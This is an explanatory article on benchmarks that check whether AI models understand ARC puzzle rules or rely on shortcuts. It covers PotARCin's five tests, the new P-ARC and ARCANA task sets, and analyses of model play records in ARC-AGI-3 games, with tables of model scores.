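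A generator can apply a rule more broadly than a solver could reasonably guess. In task a85d4709, every grid is 3×3, each row has one grey cell, and that cell's position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. ARC-GEN keeps this layout. RE-ARC's generator makes wider grids and divides them into three regions, which fits the demonstrations, though nothing in them suggests it. When the team tested the models' programs on RE-ARC's broader examples, accuracy fell to about 3 percent, so they used generators that stay close to the demonstrations.

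This choice is fair to the solver, but it leaves some shortcuts undetected, because a generator that imitates the demonstrations may reproduce their accidental patterns. PotARCin can expose rules that fail on ordinary variants of a task but will miss some that fail only on more unusual ones.

### One task through the five tests

Suppose that in the grey-cell task, grey on the left makes a row red (2), grey in the middle makes it yellow (4), and grey on the right makes it green (3). A valid pair would be:

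```
input      output
5 0 0      2 2 2
0 0 5      3 3 3
0 5 0      4 4 4
```

For each of the five tests, the model gets the task's demonstrations in a new conversation. It then has to do one of the following:

- **Definition:** Write a Python program that turns any input into its output. The program has to work on the original grids, the stored pairs and 50 new ones. The grey-cell task has only 27 possible inputs, so this check probably covers nearly all of them.
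- **Classification:** Judge whether each of five further pairs follows the rule. If the last row of the output above were red, the pair would be invalid. The model has to get all five judgements right.
- **Constrained Generation:** Make up a new valid pair. The verifier processes the model's input and checks that the result matches the model's output.
- **Editing:** Repair an invalid pair. If the last output row were red, the model could repaint it yellow or move the grey cell in the last input row to the left.
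- **Inversion:** Work backwards from an output to an input that would produce it. For an output with two green rows above a red one, the grey cells go right, right and left.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. In Constrained Generation, a model could put all three grey cells on the left and paint everything red, which would use only one of the three colour correspondences. Beger and colleagues noticed that models often gave the simplest valid example, both here and in Inversion. In Editing, the model may change up to 70 percent of the cells in each grid. In a large grid that is mostly background, that may let it replace the pair instead of repairing it.

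### Making invalid pairs

An invalid pair is useful only if it looks plausible. Beger and colleagues made them in five ways:

- They paired an input with the output of a different example of the same task, chosen to resemble the right one.
- They took a pair from another task with a similar rule. To find such tasks, they compared the task embeddings of VARC, the small vision model described earlier.
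- They used wrong answers that people had drawn in a large study of ARC.
- They damaged a verifier, for instance by removing a step, and used the output it then produced.
- They recoloured one cell, together with any connected cells of the same colour.

The verifier then confirmed that each pair broke the rule. For Editing, the team used only the last three methods.

Human mistakes were generally the hardest for models to detect. GPT-5.4 accepted 8 percent of them as valid and MiniMax M2.5 accepted 31 percent. These pairs are also the most likely to be reasonable, because the person who drew the wrong grid may have followed a different rule that fits the demonstrations. A model that accepts such a pair contradicts the official rule but may still be consistent with the demonstrations. Nobody has measured how many invalid pairs fit a different rule in this way.

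### Results on the public tasks

The team ran five models twice on all 400 tasks, mostly at low reasoning effort. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 are open-weight models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

| ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output grid | 84.2% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 63.4% | 72.9% |
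| Definition | 73.6% | 79.2% | 66.8% | 64.5% | 56.6% |
| Classification | 83.8% | 75.9% | 71.5% | 63.5% | 42.4% |
| Constrained Generation | 77.2% | 88.0% | 78.9% | 71.8% | 64.6% |
| Editing | 84.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 79.6% | 68.6% |
| Inversion | 85.1% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 85.8% | 76.6% |
| Average of the five tests (arithmetic) | 80.7% | 83.4% | 79.3% | 73.0% | 61.8% |
| All five passed | 46.6% | 58.2% | 37.6% | 38.6% | 20.6% |
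| All five, if passes were independent | 34.0% | 40.0% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 8.1% |

The models drew the correct grid on 63 to 89 percent of tasks but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 percent. On one task, GPT-5.4 solved the standard puzzle but failed all the other tests.

The ranking by how often models passed all five tests also differed from the ranking by output accuracy. Gemini and Claude had almost the same accuracy on output grids, but Gemini's rate of passing all five tests was about 21 percentage points higher. Kimi had the lowest output accuracy, yet it passed all five almost twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude.

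Kimi drew the correct output for 63 percent of tasks but produced a valid new pair for 72 percent, possibly because it could keep its own examples small and simple, while the original test grid was fixed. If so, its output accuracy understates how many rules it had found.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

A model has five chances to fail when it has to pass five tests. If it passes each one with probability *p*₁ to *p*₅, and the results are independent, it passes them all with probability

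*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

With a 95 percent chance on each test, *P* is only 77 percent. Beger and colleagues call this product the independence baseline, shown in the last row of the table. Every model beat its baseline by 7 to 18 points. Some tasks are easy in every format and others are hard in every format, so a model that passes a task in one format is more likely to pass it in the others.

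At the other extreme, if a model's failures all fell on the same tasks, it would pass all five tests as often as it passed the one it did worst on. For GPT-5.4, that would be 73.6 percent of tasks. It actually passed all five on 46.6 percent, which is closer to the baseline of 34.0 percent, so its failures were spread over many tasks.

The drop looks much smaller in the average row. GPT-5.4's average on the five tests is only 3.5 points below its output accuracy, and Kimi's is nearly 10 points above. The models were not much worse at most of the new tests than at the old one, but they were seldom reliable enough to pass all five.

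Classification has the same problem, because one wrong judgement out of five fails the whole task. The published error rates imply that GPT-5.4 judged about 96 percent of individual pairs correctly, Claude and Gemini about 93 percent, and MiniMax about 79 percent. Claude scored 71.5 percent on Classification even though it misjudged only about 7 percent of the pairs.

The definition task is strict in a different way, because a program is tested on hundreds of grids and an inverted input on only one. A program that handled 99 percent of inputs correctly would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 random inputs all correct. Some programs may therefore have failed on a rare case rather than because the model missed the idea. Few failed for lack of programming skill, since about 84 percent of the failures were programs that ran but returned a wrong grid.

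### Repeating the tests

The main results used one set of questions per task in each run. To find out whether GPT-5.4 would still pass with different questions, the team selected 20 tasks on which it had passed all five tests, leaving out those with very simple rules. They then gave it ten new sets of questions for each task.

GPT-5.4 failed at least one set on 15 of the 20 tasks, and on 11 of those it first failed within two additional sets. On average, it passed all five tests in 70 percent of the sets. If it had had an independent 70 percent chance of passing each set on every task, it would have passed all ten sets on only about 3 percent of tasks. It did so on 25 percent, so it applied some rules reliably and often failed on others.

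For Definition, the team tested the original programs on more grids instead of asking for new ones. Every program that had passed still passed, even with 10,000 additional examples. GPT-5.4 had evidently written down a rule that worked for these 20 tasks, at least for the kinds of grid the generators make. Its failures came when it had to use the rule, or find it again, in a new conversation. Constrained Generation was the least reliable test, at 83.5 percent, perhaps because each new example also had to differ from all the earlier ones.

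Asking the same kind of question repeatedly would also expose some failures, so Beger and colleagues compared it with asking in different ways, with the same number of questions for each. Using each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5 percent of trials, and using a single test five times exposed one in 20.2 percent. They consider this difference the main practical argument for testing a rule in several ways.

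The difference is small, though, and depends largely on one test, Constrained Generation. Without it, the figures are 15.0 and 14.4 percent. Repetition alone would probably have revealed most failures on these tasks. The comparison doesn't cover tasks on which GPT-5.4 never had the right rule, because the team had excluded them.

### When a model contradicts its own program

A program defines a rule in a form anyone can run, so researchers can compare its output with the model's other answers. Beger and colleagues did this for every program that was right on the demonstrations and the original test grid. The model's answer on another test matched the program's output 99.1 percent of the time when the answer was correct, but only 21.1 percent of the time when it was wrong.

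The low figure is not very surprising, because a program that handles a pair correctly must disagree with a wrong answer about that pair. For 21.1 percent of the wrong answers, the program makes the same mistake as the answer, which can happen because the programs had to be right only on the original grids. In the other four-fifths, the model gave a wrong answer although it had written a program that gets the case right, so those mistakes can't come from consistently applying a wrong rule.

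The published counts also show how common mistakes were, and how much the tests differed:

| Models with a correct program, ARC-AGI-1 (arithmetic) | Answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that agreed with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7% | 5% |
| Constrained Generation | 16% | 37% |
| Inversion | 10% | 52% |

Most of the wrong answers came from Classification, which lowers the overall agreement. In Inversion, about half the mistakes were consistent with the model's own program, but its rule differed from the official one, perhaps for a kind of input that the demonstrations didn't cover. Across all three tests, models contradicted a correct program in about 8 percent of their answers on the public tasks and 24 percent on the new tasks described below (arithmetic).

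Even without the restriction to correct programs, luck makes some answers look consistent. The models' programs agreed with 85.8 percent of their Classification answers, 77.3 percent of their Inversion answers and 73.4 percent of their new pairs. But two sets of random yes-or-no answers will often agree, while a random grid almost never matches a program's output. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which measures whether models apply a concept in a stable way, corrects for this with the formula

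adjusted agreement = (*C* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

where *C* is the observed agreement and *p* is the agreement expected by chance. About 71 percent of the Classification pairs were invalid. If the program and the model each called 71 percent of pairs invalid at random, they would agree about 59 percent of the time. The adjusted figure for Classification is then about 66 percent, which makes it the least consistent of the three tests instead of the most.

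A contradiction between two conversations is also less damning than one within a single conversation. A person who answers five questions in a row can remember the rule, whereas each model had to infer it again for every test. Models' rules for ConceptARC puzzles often changed from run to run, so a model may have found a different rule the second time. To check, researchers could show a model its own program and ask it to judge the same pairs. If it still made the mistakes, it would be failing to follow a rule it had been shown.

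### New tasks

The public training tasks favour the models. Beger and colleagues mention reports that the training data for o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 included these tasks. Programs that solve the tasks are also public. The team therefore wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, on subjects such as gravity, reflection, path-finding and pattern repair.

| P-ARC | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
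|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output grid | 31% | 45% | 64% | 17% | 24% |
| Definition | 14% | 12% | 25% | 10% | 6% |
| Classification | 36% | 19% | 27% | 25% | 14% |
| Constrained Generation | 39% | 42% | 56% | 39% | 23% |
| Editing | 34% | 32% | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Inversion | 47% | 50% | 71% | 47% | 29% |
| All five passed | 6% | 4% | 8% | 2% | 1% |

No model passed all five tests on more than 8 percent of the tasks. With 50 tasks and two runs, each model had between one and eight successes out of 100, too few to rank the models.

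The drop in scores from the public tasks has at least two possible causes, since the new tasks are unfamiliar and probably also harder. The team places their difficulty between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, based on judgement rather than measurement. Output accuracy also fell steeply, so the low scores are not specific to the five new tests.

Comparing output grids with programs is more useful than the 8 percent for working out which rule a model has. Claude drew the correct grid on 64 percent of the new tasks, but wrote a program that worked across the generated examples on only 25 percent. On the public tasks, the gap between grids and programs was 21 points. Some of Claude's correct grids on P-ARC probably came from rules that don't hold for the whole task. Others may have come from rules that Claude could apply to a grid but not put into code. Programs were also checked more strictly than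 grids, which accounts for some of the gap.

The classification results on P-ARC are hard to interpret. The models accepted 47 to 71 percent of the human-made wrong pairs as valid. Always answering "invalid" would have scored 16 percent, which is higher than MiniMax's score and only slightly lower than Gemini's. Those two scores are no evidence that either model could tell valid pairs from invalid ones.

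More reasoning would probably raise the scores. Claude passed all five tests on 37.6 percent of the public tasks with a thinking budget and 21.8 percent without one. The team didn't run the full set at high effort or test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

The larger gap is that nobody asked people to classify, edit or invert anything. Before including a P-ARC task, the team showed it to one or more colleagues who hadn't written it, and kept it if at least one of them drew the correct output. The argument from potemkin understanding depends on people who solve a puzzle also being able to do these other things, which is still an assumption for ARC. Most people who understand the grey-cell task could plausibly do all five tests, apart from writing the Python. But someone who slipped on one test in ten would pass all five only 59 percent of the time.

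### Naming what a puzzle resembles

ARCANA, the set of 200 tasks based on real objects and physical phenomena, does have human results. Participants drew the grid and wrote a sentence about what the puzzle reminded them of. In one task, ice melts where it touches hot water, and the amount of cold water at the end equals the ice and hot water combined. Someone who sees melting ice has a reason to expect the total to stay the same, which they would otherwise have to discover from the coloured cells.

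Chen and colleagues accept different analogies for a task as long as they lead to the same output grid. In one puzzle, some participants saw cats and others saw little devils, and both descriptions counted because the transformation was the same. When the designers noticed another rule that would fit, they added or changed examples to rule it out. In a clock puzzle where two rules still fitted, they preferred "turn the hour hand by 90 degrees" to "turn the pointer on the right-hand dial by 90 degrees" because they considered it more natural. They say they would revise a task if a different answer proved plausible. After the study they showed participants the solutions, and nobody reported an ambiguity. This is some evidence that the tasks are unambiguous, but it is weak because people who have just seen the official answer may not look for another.

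Eighty undergraduates gave 1,659 answers, with one try at each task. The models got up to 12 tries at each, half with digits only and half with images and a hint that the puzzle might resemble something in real life.

| ARCANA, exact grids only | Correct, single answer | Correct in at least one of 12 answers | Suitable analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.0% | 48.3% | 79.5% |
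| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.6% | 29.2% | 91.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.4% | 18.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7% | 7.2% | 37.5% |

People did better with one try than any model did with twelve. As in PotARCin, the ranking of the models depends on what they are asked to do. Gemini named a suitable analogy more often than GPT-5.2 but solved far fewer grids. On the pulley puzzles, though, Gemini recognised every pulley and solved 67 percent of the puzzles, while GPT-5.2 didn't recognise or solve any.

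The analogy scores are probably too high. The models had six attempts per task at naming an analogy, and the hint told them to look for one. Gemini mentioned gravity in 59 of the 200 tasks, compared with 7 in the human descriptions, so some of its analogies may have been stock answers. One of the researchers graded every response, so there is no way to check how often another grader would have agreed.

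The grid scores may underrate some models. Chen and colleagues left reasoning effort at each model's default, and Claude used less than a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.2. Forgiving an error of a cell or two that didn't affect the rule raised people's accuracy from 58.4 to 69.0 percent and Gemini's 12-answer score from 29.2 to 43.1 percent. Gemini had apparently found more of the rules than its original score indicates.

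Among people, a suitable analogy and a correct grid tended to go together, with a correlation of 0.39 once the slips were left out. The analogy may have helped, or easier puzzles may have made both more likely. Having the right concept may not be enough to solve a puzzle. For a puzzle about candles burning down on a cake, Chen and colleagues had models write programs based on the correct concept. Some of the programs reproduced every example but failed on the test grid, for instance by deleting parts of the candles.

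## Records of play in interactive puzzles

The solver of a static ARC puzzle gets a few demonstrations and can't ask for more. In ARC-AGI-3 games, players produce their own evidence by making moves and seeing what happens. A wrong theory tends to lead to wrong moves, and the record of play preserves both.

### How the games work

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has at most five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell, and has to find out what these controls do and what counts as winning. Nothing changes between turns. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

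A finished level scores

(*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the player took and *h* is roughly the median number among people who finished the level on their first try. A player who needs twice as many actions as *h* gets 25 percent. ARC Prize stops a model after 5*h* actions, so a finished level earns at least 4 percent, while an unfinished one earns nothing. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21.

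OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on this scale in the 25 public games.

### What went wrong in 160 runs

In spring 2026, the leading models did very poorly on interactive puzzles. On games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of the two models' play to explain these results. The records from the public games are the most useful. ARC Prize's staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

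The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then dip it to reproduce a target picture. By step 4, Opus had identified the control that turned the bucket, and by step 6, the one that poured or dipped paint. It never worked out that it had to combine them, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 took ls20, which involves key combinations, for the arcade game Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's guess that the central object "might be the ball". The models wasted moves on features that the actual games lacked. Comparing a puzzle with something familiar can also help, as the melting ice in ARCANA may have helped people.

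ARC Prize calls the third pattern "Solved the Level, Didn't Learn the Game". Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus treated clicking as the way to fill each target and never recovered.

ARC Prize gives ar25 as another example, but it fits less well. Opus correctly understood the mirrored movement in the first level and discovered the movable mirror axis in the second, but then lost the correct idea and invented rules about punching holes. The post therefore documents one clear case of a level passed on a false theory. That run scored 2.04 percent for the whole game, while the ar25 run scored 0.15 percent, even though Opus had understood its first level. A difference in the number of levels can't explain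 a gap that large, so the score on an early level is weak evidence of whether the player understood it.

The two models also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory too early and act on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to use it. On ar25, it noticed the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

ARC Prize built the games, wrote the strategies that served as the standard and picked the examples. It doesn't report how many runs showed each pattern, so we can't tell how often a model won a level without understanding it. It also doesn't provide a comparable analysis of human play, and people may sometimes complete a first level with a false theory too. GPT-5.5's explanations came from a separate mode in which it was asked to describe its thinking, because it returned no reasoning in the standard test.

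Written reasoning may also omit the actual reason for a move. This is less of a concern in the ka59 example, because Opus's moves in the second level followed the theory it had written down. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) report a similar case from outside ARC Prize in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*. An early version of their agent passed the first level of wa30 using a theory of "pushable boxes" but failed the second because it relied on the same theory.

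### How much the models could remember

In July, OpenAI argued that much of the confusion in such records came from the test's software. After each move, the software deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and brief notes, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids would fit. If the spring runs had the same limit, Opus's history would no longer have included the first level of ar25 by step 227, when Opus discovered the movable axis.

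OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with a similar arrangement:

| Model and games | Standard software | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra at high effort, unpublished games | 54.8% | 99.9% |

OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra show an even larger effect. Astra's best result with the standard software was 62.7 percent, at maximum effort. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rules out software made for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

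Poor memory is a good explanation for ar25, where the model found the right idea and then lost it. It fits ka59 less well, because Opus remembered its theory there and the theory was wrong. Deleting the reasoning may still have done some harm in ka59, since a model that sees only its conclusion has less information with which to question it.

### The rules newer models wrote down

Wu and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services, have published the most detailed analysis of a newer model's records. Their agent is a language model that can write and run Python. It gets the location of a log of every move, rather than a direct view of the board, and has to write scripts to read the log. Many of its ideas about the game therefore end up in files that other people can inspect. The researchers traced 4,786 scripts across seven runs on the public games.

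Opus 4.7 finished 116 of the 183 levels in this arrangement and scored 46.8 percent. The same model had scored zero on cd82 and cn04 in ARC Prize's examples, so those earlier records don't show the limit of the rules it could find. Wu and colleagues changed too much at once to show which change helped. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5 scored between 96.9 and 99.95 percent in three runs. The public games are easier than the unpublished ones and may have appeared in a model's training data, so *ARC-AGI-3* warns against treating scores on them as a measure of progress.

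The scripts are more informative than the scores. When Opus 5 reached the sixth level of su15, it rewrote the simulator it had made for the fifth. It left unchanged the five functions that contained the game's rules and replaced the four that described the player's disc, the other pieces, the units chasing the disc and the winning condition. Opus 4.7 had failed to separate the rules from such details in ka59. The functions also seem to deal with objects and goals, not just cells and coordinates, although that impression depends partly on the researchers' descriptions.

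The agents sometimes mistook a fact about one level for a rule of the game. The worst errors occurred when an agent wrote a number that was correct for one level into a script, then reused the script on a level where the number was wrong. This happened in three runs of the same game. Making the number an input that the agent had to supply again for each level fixed the problem.

The agents' written notes are a less reliable guide to the rules they were using. The agents added corrections but never deleted the claims they corrected, and they settled contradictions by going back to the log. Someone who read only the notes could easily think an agent was still using a rule it had already dropped.

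Another advantage of a program is that the agent can test it against all its past moves. *Schema* (2026) describes agents that are required to do this. When the researchers removed the requirement, one agent changed how its program identified the active piece. The new version made better predictions on the current level, but its agreement with the full history fell from 97.7 to 65.2 percent. The change was a shortcut of the kind found in static puzzles, and the earlier moves were enough to reveal it.

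### Whether counting actions makes shortcuts harder

Counting actions penalizes blind search. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition, which scored 12.58 and 6.71 percent, tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. ARC Prize also ran programs that pressed controls at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that players couldn't pass any level after the first by luck alone. First levels are easier to win by luck, and random play wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

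But a false theory doesn't lower the score if it leads to the same moves, as it did on the first level of ka59. Thinking doesn't count toward the score either. As Wu and colleagues point out, an agent can run scripts on its log without using moves, so it can test any number of rules against the moves it has already made and keep whichever fits. A reasoning model can do the same with the demonstrations in a static puzzle. The scoring also discourages some useful checks, because a player whose theory is working has to use extra moves to find out whether a different theory would work as well.

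A player can have the rule and still take many actions. In another *Schema* experiment, an agent started a level with a program that had correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves it was checked on. The agent had no planning tool, so it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the full system took 65. If *h* were 65, the slower agent would score about 8 percent, even though its program was just as accurate on the recorded moves.

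Researchers can separate finding a rule from using it by testing a model with and without the rules. In *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based discovery games, Google's Gemini finished seven of eight levels when it had the rules and two when it didn't. The run without rules was shorter, at 1,039 steps against 1,558, which may explain some of the difference. Still, Gemini could evidently apply rules that it had failed to discover. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for the spring runs on ARC-AGI-3, where it would show how many of the failures came from not knowing the rules.

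The sequence of levels is probably more useful than the action count for exposing shortcuts. Designers deliberately change the layout, the objects or the winning condition at each new level. In a six-level game, a theory that happens to work on the first level can still fail on the other five, which carry 20/21 of the score. By contrast, the three test grids of a ConceptARC task often share the coincidental feature that a shortcut depends on.

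### What GPT-6 Astra's score shows

Astra's score of 99.9 percent means that it finished almost every level of the unpublished games. ARC Prize reports that it also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. To do this, a player would probably need rules that correctly predict the effects of its moves, and a correct idea of the goal. Practice on generated lookalikes may have helped, as it may have with the static puzzles. But *ARC-AGI-3* says the unpublished games differ in kind from the public ones, so even a well-practised model would have to work out much of each game as it played.

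This is better evidence of rule discovery than a high score on static puzzles, but it doesn't show whether Astra's rules use the designers' concepts. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of play. Nobody has published labels for those rules like the ones Beger and colleagues gave to ConceptARC rules. A rule about coordinates could predict every move in a game as well as a rule about objects pushing one another, if no level included a case where the two rules predict different results.

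The highest-scoring runs are also the hardest to interpret, because the software behind the 99.9 percent score keeps Astra's reasoning in a form that ARC Prize describes as "opaque". The standard software makes Astra carry its knowledge forward in notes, so those lower-scoring runs are a better place to look for its rules. Researchers could then take a game Astra has finished and add a level where the rule in its notes and the designer's rule require different moves.
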